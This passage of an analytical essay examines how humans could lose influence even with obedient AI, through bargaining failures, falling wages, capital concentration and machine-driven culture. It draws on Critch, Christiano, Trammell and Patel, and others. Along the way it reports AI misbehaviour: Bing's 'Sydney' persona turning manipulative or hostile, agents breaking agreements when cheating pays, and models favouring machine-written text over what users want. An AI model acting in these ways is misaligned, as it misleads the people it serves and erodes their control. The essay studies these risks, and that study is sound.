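Experiments could help settle the disagreement between Kosoy and Torges. Researchers could give pairs of AI agents the payoffs of Ashby and Birch, vary the cost of inspection, and count how often the agents sign an agreement. They would also need to count how often the agents break it when cheating has the higher payoff, including in runs where a principal orders them to cheat, because agents that often sign agreements may not keep them.

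Shulman argued instead that the boards don't have to solve their problem alone. Governments regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers don't lie to them, leaders will learn that unregulated competition is likely to kill them along with everyone else. He thought a bargain was feasible because a handful of powers hold most of the world's economic and military strength. He concluded that good alignment between each AI and its user "basically blocks the scenarios above", except in a world where AI lets tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone can stop them. He also thought the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks.

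Critch was less optimistic. He gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures will keep loosening control over their technology until humanity dies out this century. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at 3% or less. Both are personal estimates, and he said they were much lower than he would have given three years earlier.

Shulman's argument is strong where the danger is death, since leaders don't want to die, but much weaker for gradual disempowerment. The finance minister's AI told her that slowing automation would cost her the tax revenue, not that automation would kill her. A government can impose a rule on both hammer-makers, but it will only do so if it cares enough about the reviewers, and it may not need them for its survival or its budget.

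### How much does it cost to care about people?

Much of the optimists' confidence comes from a different argument, that preserving human values is only a small disadvantage even under intense competition. Shulman made it in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He imagined two advanced civilizations that start colonizing an otherwise empty universe from nearby places at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts devote no resources to happiness and only want to expand as quickly as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could claim the stars at close to maximum speed and do most of the enjoying afterwards.

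The difference matters because if the Locusts were bound to take almost everything, there would be little point in trying to prevent it. If the two sides split the universe evenly without waste, the result could be half as good as the Eudaimonians having all of it.

Christiano used the same reasoning against Critch. Suppose the average investor saves 99% of her income and you save 95%, spending the rest on a good life. He estimated that your share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. This rough estimate is, if anything, too pessimistic. If a fortune grows in proportion to the share of income its owner reinvests, yours would grow about 6,900-fold while the average one grew 10,000-fold, so you would lose a bit under a third of your share. You would be poorer than your rivals but several thousand times richer than when you started. Christiano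 added that taxes typically transfer far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. He thought war and insecure property rights were more obvious ways for competition to do harm.

Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he expected the trouble to come earlier, while several powers were racing. In his example, two cultures both want to preserve human values. A subculture that favours efficiency above everything else emerges in one of them, but so subtly that no leader calls a meeting to discuss it. The subculture makes its own culture more productive, and by the time the other culture feels threatened, the first culture's leaders can no longer control it. The second culture then lets a similar subculture develop.

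Christiano asked why the efficiency-lovers would win, when people who care about human flourishing can also invest. Critch thought that those people would often find it easiest to copy or invest in the power-seekers, who would then coordinate well because they all want the same thing. Christiano doubted this, because an American widget-maker that freely shared its know-how with Chinese widget-makers would lose out to one that charged for it. He saw no reason for the two widget industries to cooperate better than the two countries. Critch's most concrete answer was that automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but their owners would presumably welcome that deal as well. Christiano's argument seems stronger here. A later reviewer who admired Critch's post raised the related doubt that its scenarios assume much of the economy always makes the most efficient change, and neglect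 both customer backlash and large firms' ability to stay inefficient for years.

But the cost argument only works for people who already own something. Christiano put the global savings rate at about 25%. If a household reinvests 25% of its income while power-seekers reinvest everything, then on the same simple assumption, its wealth grows tenfold while theirs grows 10,000-fold, and its share falls by 99.9%. A household with a large fortune can avoid this by living on a small fraction of its income, but one that lives on wages has nothing to reinvest.

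The cost argument has another limit that matters more for gradual disempowerment. It is about values, while Ashby and Birch were paying for review. A Eudaimonian fleet could expand at full speed and fill the stars with happy people without ever consulting anyone at home. Its builders' values would survive, but their descendants might have no influence over anything it did. Spending 5% of your income on a good life is a small sacrifice, but waiting for a committee of people to approve each decision could put you far behind rivals who decide in seconds.

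The gap between the two costs depends on how often people need to decide. Shareholders today have real power over a company although most vote no more than once a year, and an automated company could hold an annual meeting without losing many customers. So people might keep their influence without losing much business if they decided rarely but could reverse anything important when they did. This would be Christiano's answer in practice, because his aligned firm hands things back when its owners ask. It works only if people still understand enough to know what to ask for, and if things can still be handed back after the rest of the economy has been built around them.

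### When no principal objects

The owners of Ashby and Birch both regretted the outcome. In a second version of the game, each firm gains $2 million by delegating, whatever the other does. The 6,000 residents of the town where the hammers are made lose $6 million, or $1,000 each, because the reviewers lose their salaries and the firms stop paying attention to local complaints. The owners and residents together are $2 million worse off. But both advisers recommend delegating, both owners are pleased, and if the firms talk to each other, they will agree to go ahead. Better bargaining between the principals would not help, because neither wants a different outcome.

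The residents may have loyal AI assistants too, but those can only help them protest.

Even a company's owners can lose out in this way. A commenter on Critch's post observed that firms try to raise the value of their shares, which is not the same as benefiting their shareholders. A person can own stock in a company that is poisoning them, or in two competitors, one of which gains a little by destroying the other. An AI that perfectly serves a company can therefore harm its owners, so it matters a lot whether "the principal" means a person or an institution.

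Critch's post includes a similar case from the research group AI Impacts, in which a man named Bob makes a deal with an AI. Bob gets a great business and the AI gets the future, while everybody else is worse off. That case requires a misaligned AI that wants the future, but the hammer town shows that the pursuit of ordinary profit can lead to the same result.

The economist Ronald Coase's 1960 work offers a well-known answer to harms like this one. He argued that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will bargain until no further deal could benefit everyone. The residents would pay up to $6 million to keep human reviewers, and the firms would give up delegation for anything over $4 million. A $5 million deal benefits everyone, since the residents pay $1 million less than human review is worth to them and each firm collects $2.5 million for giving up something worth $2 million.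 If the law instead gave the town a right to human review, the firms would have to buy it, and they wouldn't pay $6 million for something worth $4 million to them. Humans keep doing the reviews under either rule, and the law only determines whether the residents have to pay for it.

In real towns, bargaining costs money. The deal is worth $2 million more than it costs, or about $333 per resident. If it costs more than that to find each person, explain the issue to her, learn what she wants and collect her money, there is no deal.

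Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), thinks AI could change this. Krier leads the Frontier Policy Development team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, as a positive vision of a society with very advanced AI. He suggests that AI agents could bargain on behalf of individuals. In the hammer town, this would remove the obstacle that kept the residents out of the bargain. Their 6,000 assistants could ask them what human review is worth to them, negotiate with the firms' AIs and settle the matter overnight, perhaps for a few cents each.

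This is probably the most promising reply to the problem of outsiders, since it gives them a way into decisions that firms now make without them. It still faces several difficulties:

- The loyal assistants would undermine the deal. A resident who claims not to care about human review pays nothing and keeps the benefit if the others pay. Her assistant, asked honestly how she can come out ahead, should recommend saying so. If enough assistants give this advice, the residents don't raise the money. They are back in the prisoner's dilemma, with 6,000 players instead of two.

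- Firms might learn to make threats. A company that has received $2.5 million for not delegating has a reason to announce other harmful plans that it never really wanted to carry out.

- People can only offer what they have. A resident who has lost her salary may care as much about human review as she did before, but she may not be able to find $833 for her share of the payment. Bargaining protects people's influence only while they have something to bargain with.

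- People might hate it. A reader of the Cosmos Institute's blog, which published Krier's essay, thought that much of his world was possible already and that humans dislike setting prices on good and bad things. The reader wasn't convinced that handing the decisions to an AI agent would solve this.

The usual solution to the first difficulty is a tax, which everyone has to pay whatever their assistant advises. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues for something close to this on a much larger scale. People have some wishes of their own and may have others that most people share. If they act alone, each will mostly fund their own, although all might prefer that everybody funded the shared ones. The gains from agreeing to do that grow with the number of people who hold power, so Forethought recommends distributing power widely. But it also warns against highly fragmented governance,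 because the agreement needs large-scale coordination, which it thinks taxation could provide.

The hammer town example shows why fragmentation matters. The town can tax its residents to pay the firms not to delegate, and this works as long as the firms stay. But if forty towns compete for hammer factories, the firms can collect payments from whichever town is most desperate and may still delegate somewhere else.

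### Small errors and changed minds

During his exchange with Christiano, Critch objected to treating a number very close to 1 as if it were exactly 1. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero. He meant this as a warning against calling a system "aligned" when it is only very nearly aligned, not as a model of how companies behave, but the same arithmetic can be used as one. Suppose each decision an AI makes preserves 99.99% of what its principal wanted, and the next decision starts from there. Half of what the principal wanted is lost after about 6,900 decisions, and a busy automated company might make that many in a morning.

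The calculation assumes that the errors never cancel out and that nobody corrects them. If people instead check after every 100 decisions and correct the errors, the company never falls below 99% of what its owners wanted. Critch mentioned that sufficiently well-aligned systems might also correct themselves, but he doubted that this was likely enough to rely on.

So an error rate that looks harmless can leave a company 99% faithful or not faithful at all, depending on whether people keep checking, and Ashby and Birch gave up checking. A modest bargaining failure, costing each firm a fifth of its profit, might remove the one thing that stops small errors from compounding. This combination is probably the best version of Critch's story. It requires the AIs themselves to miss the drift, since an aligned AI that noticed would tell its board, but it doesn't require an AI that knowingly lets its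 directors suffocate. Christiano said he was happy to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He objected that the AIs in Critch's story know about something much better for their principals and don't do it, which is more than a small error.

Small errors might also matter without building up. One commenter imagined two AIs whose goals were nine-tenths human values and one-tenth control of resources. When each plays its best response to the other, the only stable result is a struggle over resources that makes the Earth uninhabitable. The commenter saw a problem with the example, because AIs that bargain this badly would probably be bad at acquiring resources too. Neither case strictly belongs to a world of obedient AIs, since an AI that is 99.99% faithful is not quite doing what its principal wants, but a world of almost faithful AIs is likely the closest anyone will get.

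Changes in what principals want would be harder to detect than any of this. Ashby's owner may have cared a great deal about her reviewers when she first delegated. After ten years of taking all her advice from an AI that is very good at running a company without them, she may sincerely think they were a waste of money. No inspector would find a breach, and no adviser would have a reason to warn her. Something like this happens at the end of Critch's tale of the two cultures, where the technology is aligned with its users but they no longer care much whether humanity survives.

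## The economy: wages, ownership and control of spending

The residents of the hammer town could offer money to keep human reviewers only while they earned salaries. Most people are in the same position. They influence what firms make mainly by buying things, and they can buy things mainly because firms need their work.

Kulveit and colleagues give two figures for the United States that show how much money circulates this way. Consumer spending stays at around 70% of GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year, and around 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. In early 2025 they described that labour share as remarkably stable for over a century. This may slightly overstate its stability, since Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, set out to explain how pay can rise while labour's share of income falls. For example, if an economy doubles in size while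 the labour share drops from 60% to 45%, total pay still rises by half.

An imaginary economy produces $100 of goods a year and has no government. Workers earn $60 and spend $54. The owners of firms earn $40 and spend $16. Total consumption is $70, as in America, and the other $30 goes into new machines and buildings. If AI then pushes workers' share of income down to 10%, and both groups still spend the same fractions of their income, workers spend $9 of every $100, owners spend $36, and $55 goes into machines and buildings. If output has also grown tenfold, workers spend $90 instead of $54, so they live better. But the share of spending they control has fallen from 54% to 9%.

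The economy may keep growing even if fewer customers have jobs, although some people argue that automation must stop before this point because firms need customers. The income from production always goes to somebody, so if workers get less of it, owners get more. Firms then sell yachts to the owners or data centres to one another, which changes what the economy makes.

### Pay before and after the last human task

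Machines have been replacing people for two centuries, and pay has risen enormously. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel give the standard explanation that labour and capital (everything productive besides labour) complement each other. A person has only two hands, so a third hammer is worth much less than the first two. As hammers accumulate, each one becomes less valuable and the hands that use them become more valuable. Trammell and Patel think this has kept capital's share of income in rich countries between 20% and 40%. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

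They expect advanced AI and robotics to end this, because a robot that needs no human workers stays useful however many robots there are. The share of income that goes to the robots' owners would then rise towards 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to their essay, Albrecht agrees that firms have not found it easy to replace labour with capital, and thinks this could plausibly change once robots can do enough of what workers do.

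How pay changes along the way is less obvious. Suppose building a house takes ten tasks, each task takes one person a day, and a town has 100 builders. Machines take over the tasks one at a time and cost almost nothing to run. The builders are the only scarce input, so they collect nearly the whole value of each house.

| Tasks left for people | Houses built per day | Pay per builder, in houses per day |
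|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 0 | As many as the machines can manage | 0.02 |

The last row assumes that a machine can do the final task for 2% of the value of a house. Nobody will pay a person more than that for the same work, so pay falls from one house a day to a fiftieth of a house. This is a fifth of what builders earned before automation started.

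Real machines cost money, and builders who lose one kind of work can look for another, so wages would not climb or drop this steeply. But some economists do expect wages to rise and then fall. *AI May Lift Wages — Then Crush Them, Professors Say* (Spirlet, 2025) describes a Brookings Institution paper in which AI first raises pay by making workers more productive, the gains slow once human workers become the bottleneck, and pay then falls as automation spreads.

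The builders' bargaining power rises and falls with their pay. When one task remains, a single worker on strike prevents one house a day from being built, ten times the damage she could have done at the start. If the real economy resembles this example, rising wages are poor evidence that people will keep their bargaining power, because wages would rise fastest shortly before they lost it.

Some tasks may always be left to people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports on a paper which concludes that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever a human worker can) would not automate most jobs because they are not worth the trouble. Many people would then keep their salaries, but they would keep much less of their influence, since an employee whose job the company never bothered to automate probably can't do it much harm by walking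 out.

Some models give more optimistic results for pay. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) estimate a model of the labour market in which AI speeds up some tasks, simplifies others and automates the rest, while workers change occupations and learn new skills. FairTax, a campaign for a national sales tax, quotes their headline result in *AI raises average wages by 21% and substantially reduces' wage inequality*. Because workers in the model adapt by moving to other occupations, the result is a better guide to the middle rows of the table than to the bottom one.

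*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three scenarios, none of which runs past 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by then and raises unemployment by about a tenth of a point. Wages rise in all three, which the paper presents as good news, but The State of AI, a website that went through the paper's alternative runs, found that this result depends on one assumption, roughly that the data-centre boom continues. When the value used for that assumption is halved, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21.3% higher than it would be without AI, but the average wage is 9.2% lower.

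### A boom that runs down people's savings

Capital is also the source of the problem in *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015), which simulates an economy where better technology eventually makes everyone poorer. The model has two goods. "Corn" stands for whatever machines can produce, and firms make it from capital and code. "Prayers" stand for services that only people can perform. Each person lives for two periods of 30 to 40 years, working in the first and living on savings in the second. High-tech workers can either write code or say prayers.

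At the start, code is worthless after one period. An invention then allows 70% of it to survive into the next period, equivalent to losing about 1% a year. New code becomes more valuable, coders' pay rises sharply, and workers move from prayer to programming. The generation that is young and working when the invention arrives gets a lifetime welfare gain equal to 14.2% of its resources.

But the code accumulates. Firms that already own plenty of it need new programmers only to replace what wears out, so workers compete with code written by earlier generations. Pay falls, and the young, who save out of their pay, save less. They also spend some of their savings on rights to old code, which leaves less for physical capital. After six periods the economy has over 50% more code and 65% less capital, and it produces less than it did before the invention.

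How bad this gets depends heavily on how much people save. Benzell and colleagues ran the model with a young generation that saves 20% of its resources and with one that saves 85%:

| Change from the starting point | Young save 20% | Young save 85% |
|---|---|---|
| National income at its peak | +7.8% | +25.6% |
| National income in the long run | −4.2% | +16.8% |
| Wages at their peak | +7.6% | +20.5% |
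| Wages in the long run | −24.8% | −2.2% |

In the low-saving run, labour's share of income rises slightly from 75% and then falls to 57.5%. People born in the long run are 16.5% worse off than they would be if nobody had invented anything.

The model's most important assumption is that people are selfish and leave nothing to their children. Benzell and colleagues acknowledge that if people cared about their descendants as much as themselves, a shortage of capital would push up interest rates, families would save more, and the slump would not happen. Kotlikoff defends the assumption in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, arguing that there is hardly any evidence of widespread generosity between generations in rich countries. He also reports that one journal after another rejected the paper as "too conjectural". The slump also disappears if code can fully replace physical capital. Using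 a related model in *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) found that small improvements in robots can hurt people in the long run, while large ones help them.

The model is weak as a forecast, and it is also milder than the house-building example because people can always go back to saying prayers. It is most useful here for linking wages to ownership. Most families that own anything bought it with someone's wages, so a fall in wages also reduces how much capital the next generation will have.

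### What the job figures show

In August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported on a revised version of "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a study of employment in jobs that AI can partly do. The study found no widespread displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, and the gap had widened since the earlier version.

We would expect this pattern if firms were using AI for the work they used to give beginners. It would be worrying even if the total number of jobs never changed, because people learn a trade in their first job and often start saving there. But Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* gives several reasons for caution. Exposed jobs differ from others in how much firms over-hired during the pandemic, how easily people can do them from home, and how much they depend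 on immigrants or suffer from tariffs, and any of these differences could produce a gap. Brookings adds that earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data.

Other evidence, including the survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, points to little or no effect so far. A column reprinted in The Jackpot's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* nevertheless cites that survey as evidence that AI leads firms to replace workers with capital. That reading seems to rely more on the small cuts executives predicted than on the effects they had already seen. The column also cites Minniti and colleagues (2026) for a drop in labour's share of income.

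The data seem consistent both with a slow start to large-scale replacement and with a technology that will rearrange jobs as earlier ones did. In the house-building example, a survey taken when five tasks were left would find that nobody had lost their job and everybody's pay had doubled.

### Could people live off the machines?

The main reply to this is that people won't need wages if they own the capital. On this view, humanity becomes something like a landed gentry, living well on rents from an economy that AI runs.

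People own very different amounts of capital. Trammell and Patel note that about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth, and that 42% owned no stock in 2022. About half the wealth of the poorest half is in housing, and a cheap house isn't used to make computers, robots or energy. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. For Americans it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. If wages vanished and everybody held the same mix of assets, income inequality would rise to today's level of wealth inequality. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

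The owners might not keep their position either. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares humanity to the European aristocracy. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital, controlled politics, and lived in an economy that badly needed investment. Within 100 to 200 years they had at most a minor role. Beren thinks this happened because factories and railways were a new kind of capital, most of the growth went to newcomers, and landlords who understood farming did not know what a site was worth to a mill owner, so they could not charge accordingly. He argues that index funds don't solve this problem today because they hold established companies and miss most start-ups.

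Commenters on the LessWrong post *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disagreed about what happened to Europe's nobility. One said that the nobles' heirs are still very rich on average. Others replied that we notice only the families that survived, and that 18th-century Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles, few of whom have descendants living on rents. I don't think these positions conflict, since a duke's descendants can be richer than he was but have far less influence, which would be relative disempowerment.

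### How a large share becomes a small one

Beren's argument depends on compounding. If newcomers capture 1% of the new value in each round of growth, the original owners' share halves after about 69 rounds. He thinks incumbents have usually kept less than half, in which case five rounds leave them with about 3% or less.

The same idea works with growth rates. Let households own a share *s₀* of all capital today, and let capital outside households grow faster than theirs by *g* a year. After *t* years the households' share is

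s(t) = s₀ / (s₀ + (1 − s₀)e^(gt))

Suppose households start with 90%, which is generous.

| Years from now | Outside capital grows 2 points faster | Outside capital grows 5 points faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 77% | 42% |
| 100 | 55% | 6% |
| 200 | 14% | 0.04% |

Households lose their majority after 110 years in the middle column and after 44 in the right-hand one. The timing depends only on the gap in growth rates. If households' own capital grows by 3% a year, they are about twenty times richer after a century in both columns, and someone looking at their bank balances would see nothing wrong.

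A gap can come from spending, as it did for Christiano's savers. Someone who spends 2% of her wealth each year falls behind by 2 percentage points. American law requires charitable foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, and a household that did the same would be in the right-hand column. A gap can also come from lower returns. Trammell and Patel note that private firms, which ordinary savers mostly can't invest in, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

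But the gap might be very small. In a booming economy, a family with a large fortune could live very well on a thousandth of it each year, and with a gap of 0.1 percentage points households would still own 89% after a century. If everybody earned and saved at the same rate, shares would never change. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a description of such a world as "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". The ownership reply is therefore sensitive to the size of the gap, which nobody knows.

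### Who owns the rest?

Beren imagined that the missing share would go to independent AI agents building up money of their own, which obedient AIs don't do. One LessWrong commenter argued that if people had a competitive way to align AI, they would probably keep most of the capital. The commenter compared this to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats' share of the capital came with an equal share of industrialists and workers devoted entirely to making them richer. Beren partly agrees, since he sees little economic incentive to build AIs that pursue their own ends. So if every AI serves a human principal, the missing share must go to other people or institutions.

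They could be a few very rich people. Trammell and Patel expect that, without strong redistribution, those who were richest when AI replaced labour, or their heirs, will eventually own nearly everything, especially those who save most. In that case "households" in the formula means ordinary households, and the result is power concentration.

States could also own the capital, through national investment funds or state-owned companies. Citizens' influence over that capital would then depend on their influence over the state.

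When a firm reinvests everything it earns, its shareholders still benefit because their shares become more valuable. Reinvestment takes wealth out of people's hands only if no living person can get at the money, for example because a foundation owns the firm or because firms own each other in a circle. Trammell and Patel expect more arrangements of this kind. Families can already set up trusts that leave wealth to their descendants without letting them spend it quickly, and it may be much easier to commit an AI to a policy than to commit a human trustee to one. A century after a founder's death, a perfectly aligned AI that no living person has the authority to stop could still be following her instruction to keep her fund growing.

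All of this assumes that property rights last. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to assume both AI that dominates everything and stable property law. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, similarly says that Trammell and Patel rely on implicit assumptions that are unlikely to hold. The objection is weaker if AIs are obedient, because an owner's AI will defend her property if she asks. But other people have obedient AIs too, and a government could use its own to seize her data centre.

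### Owning capital and directing it

A household can own substantial capital and have no say in how it is used. Beren thinks shareholders have little power over managers even now, because managers know the business better, care about it more than an investor with stakes in 500 companies does, and control daily operations. He expects AI to make this worse by running companies faster than investors can follow.

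Obedient AI would help with part of this. A sole owner would have an AI manager that never hides anything from her, but a small shareholder would not, because the manager would obey the board. The small shareholder's own AI assistant could read every company's reports and cast all her votes, which is more than most investors manage today, but she would still hold only a tiny share of the votes in each company.

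Even a perfectly informed shareholder with loyal managers has to earn as much as everybody else and spend very little of it to keep her share of the economy. Suppose two women each have $10 million earning 10% a year. One spends half of her $1 million income on a school and a boat, so teachers and shipbuilders do work that she wants done, but her fortune grows 5 points more slowly than it would if she spent nothing. The other reinvests the whole million wherever returns are highest, as any fund would. She keeps her share, but the economy looks almost exactly as it would if she didn't exist. If she instead chose investments she believes in and accepted an 8% return, her fortune would grow 2 points more slowly.

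People can use each dollar of their capital either to steer the economy or to keep up with its growth, but not both. They lose little if a little steering is enough, but a lot if they want something expensive, such as an economy that grows more slowly and keeps humans in charge. If all households chose that together while they still owned 90% of everything, they could probably have it. A household that chose it alone would fall behind the others without changing the economy much.

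Spreading shareholdings evenly would not restore implicit alignment either, because dividends give people money without making them needed. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* focuses mainly on people no longer being needed, rather than on inequality between them, and adds that AI will make existing powers harder to dislodge.

### Can taxes fix it?

The obvious remedy is for governments to tax capital and give the proceeds to everybody. The ownership formula shows that the tax need not be enormous. Suppose a government taxes capital outside households at a fixed rate each year, and households invest what they receive. Their share of capital then settles at the tax rate divided by the gap. With a gap of 2 points, a tax of 1.8% a year keeps households at 90% indefinitely, and a tax of 1% lets their share fall to 50%, where it stays. With a gap of 5 points, keeping them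 at 90% requires a tax of 4.5% a year.

This works only if households save the money. If they spend it, the 1% tax only reduces the gap from 2 points to 1, so their share falls half as fast. A basic income can therefore keep people comfortable even as they lose control. Trammell and Patel make the same distinction, and argue that only redistributing capital itself would keep its ownership widely spread. They favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones, because people seem to care less about money they leave to their heirs than about money they will spend themselves.

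In models by Sachs and colleagues and by Benzell and colleagues, redistribution between generations can ensure that everyone gains from better robots. In *Robots Are Us*, however, restricting the supply of labour or weakening intellectual property rights can make matters worse. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, study how different combinations of faster growth, job losses and a rising capital share would affect American government debt, and stress that the nature, timing and size of the changes are highly uncertain.

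A capital tax has two serious drawbacks. It discourages saving, which would matter more than it does today, because in an economy that grows by building more robots, less saving means permanently slower growth. Capital can also leave the country. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she puts all her new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital as the other after around a decade. If it earns 100%, this takes less than a year. Robot factories would also be easier to move than today's factories, since they wouldn't need to be near skilled workers.

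Land can't move, so governments could tax it without driving it abroad. But owners of land and other natural resources currently receive only about 5% of the world's income, so a tax could raise at most that much. That would be useful but far too little to hold the ownership share steady for long.

The remaining option is agreement between countries, which the finance minister in the trading country didn't have. Trammell and Patel think AI might make it easier to catch governments that cheat, but they also think agreements will become harder to enforce. A tax haven today has a small economy because it has few people, so larger countries can punish it at little economic loss to themselves. If machines do all the work, a small country that attracts enough capital could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and might then be strong enough to threaten anyone who tried to punish it.

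## Culture: what spreads when machines make and select it

A household with money can push the economy towards what it wants, but it learns what to want from the culture around it. Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to cover beliefs, habits, values, art and media, and they borrow ideas from evolutionary theory to explain how it changes. Recipes, slogans and inheritance rules are all cultural variants, and the variants people copy most survive.

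Until now every cultural variant has needed people to adopt it and pass it on, which has kept culture roughly compatible with human life. Variants that helped people, such as money or a good way of settling disputes, tended to spread because the communities that had them did well. Harmful variants could do only limited damage, because a community they ruined would lose out to its neighbours and stop passing them on. Even a fairly harmless doctrine can run out of followers. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today.

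The limit is loose. A variant can hurt people for centuries if it offers them something in return, as foot-binding did in China, where it crippled girls but improved their marriage prospects. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that the need for hosts has guarded against the most extreme cases. People also steer culture on purpose, through schools, criticism and decisions about what may appear online.

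### Sydney

Printing presses and video cameras changed how culture spread, but people still had to create the works and decide which ones they liked. AI can create works, pass them on and choose which ones deserve attention. Kulveit and colleagues think it is the first technology that could gradually replace people in all of these roles.

Their example is Sydney, a personality that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes slipped into in early 2023. It was moody and defensive about its identity, and could be manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and companies trained later models on data that included those texts. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, falls into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting. They see Sydney as an early cultural strain that persists partly because machines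 can easily represent and reproduce it.

The example fits their theory only in part. People did most of the early copying because a chatbot with a temper made a good story, so human taste selected Sydney in the ordinary way. The new element is that models now store the character and can produce it for someone who has never heard of it. Companies have had some success in suppressing it by modifying their public models, which suggests that deliberate control still works when the stakes are small. The original Sydney was also not obedient, since hardly anyone wants a search engine to insult them, so in a world of obedient AIs it would appear only when somebody asked for it.

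### Changed selection and faster evolution

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that machines may select culture differently from people, favouring variants that AIs can easily understand and pass on, or that benefit AI systems. They also suggest that culture may evolve faster, because machines can produce and test far more variants than people can. They expect faster evolution to lead to more addictive entertainment, more compelling conspiracy theories and more absolutist moralities, while leaving societies less time to build resistance.

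Culture can evolve faster without any AI disobeying or displeasing anyone. Suppose a magazine's staff try five headlines a week. They would find one as catchy as the best in 5,000 about once every 19 years. If the editor has an AI write and test 5,000 headlines a day, she gets one that catchy every day. The AI has done what she asked and readers have clicked on what they liked, but nobody involved is used to seeing such catchy headlines every day.

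If AIs are obedient, the argument that they will change which culture spreads only partly holds. Cultural variants would no longer spread because they benefit AI systems, since an obedient AI has no interests of its own to favour. But an AI's taste can still affect what spreads whenever people let it choose for them and don't look closely at how it chooses.

Obedient AIs also weaken the old limit on harmful variants, though they don't remove it. A destructive ideology used to need thousands of believers to print its books, run its meetings and recruit their neighbours. One rich believer could have such AIs do all of that. If he left his money to a trust with instructions to continue, the AIs could keep preaching after the last believer had died.

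### A shared taste for machine prose

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models choose differently from people. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plots from Wikipedia. Five models each wrote a version of every text. Each model then recommended a product, paper or film after seeing one human version and one machine version of the same item. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

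They also asked people to choose between versions without telling them who had written each one. The table gives the share of choices that went to the machine's version.

| Text | Models choosing | People choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Products, by GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts, by GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Film plots, by GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, by GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts, by GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
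| Film plots, by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap is very large for products and modest or absent elsewhere. The human data are limited, as only 13 research assistants took part, six for each type of text.

A simple calculation from the GPT-4 product figures, taken at face value, shows how such a taste could change a culture. Suppose half the listings on a site are machine-written, and sellers copy the style of whatever sold in the last round. After three rounds, the machine style falls to about 15% of listings if people do the shopping and passes 99% if AI assistants do. With a mixture of shoppers, its share grows once assistants make slightly more than a quarter of the purchases, so the human style could disappear even while most customers still preferred it.

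In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) questioned whether the models were recognising AI authorship at all, since the texts contain no statement of who wrote them. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accepted that the models might only be reacting to a familiar style, but argued that this would still be a fault, because an assistant would be treating the style of a description as evidence about the product.

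That makes it a tiny failure of obedience too, since a shopper who asks for the best kettle doesn't want the best-described one. But she is unlikely to notice, and she loses nothing if the two kettles are equally good. Sellers who write their own descriptions, however, must either accept fewer sales or pay for an AI to rewrite them. Laurito and colleagues call this cost a "gate tax".

Competition between many AI systems might keep culture varied if each model favoured its own style. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid trials and found no clear evidence that models do. They chose their own writing about 2 percentage points more often than their general tastes predicted, which could easily be chance, and the experiment could not reliably have detected a difference smaller than about 3 points. But all five models, which came from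 four companies in the United States, France and China, chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. If their successors also share a taste, a world of many powers could still have a fairly uniform machine culture. The five models are several generations old, so this is worth testing again.

### When people get what they ask for

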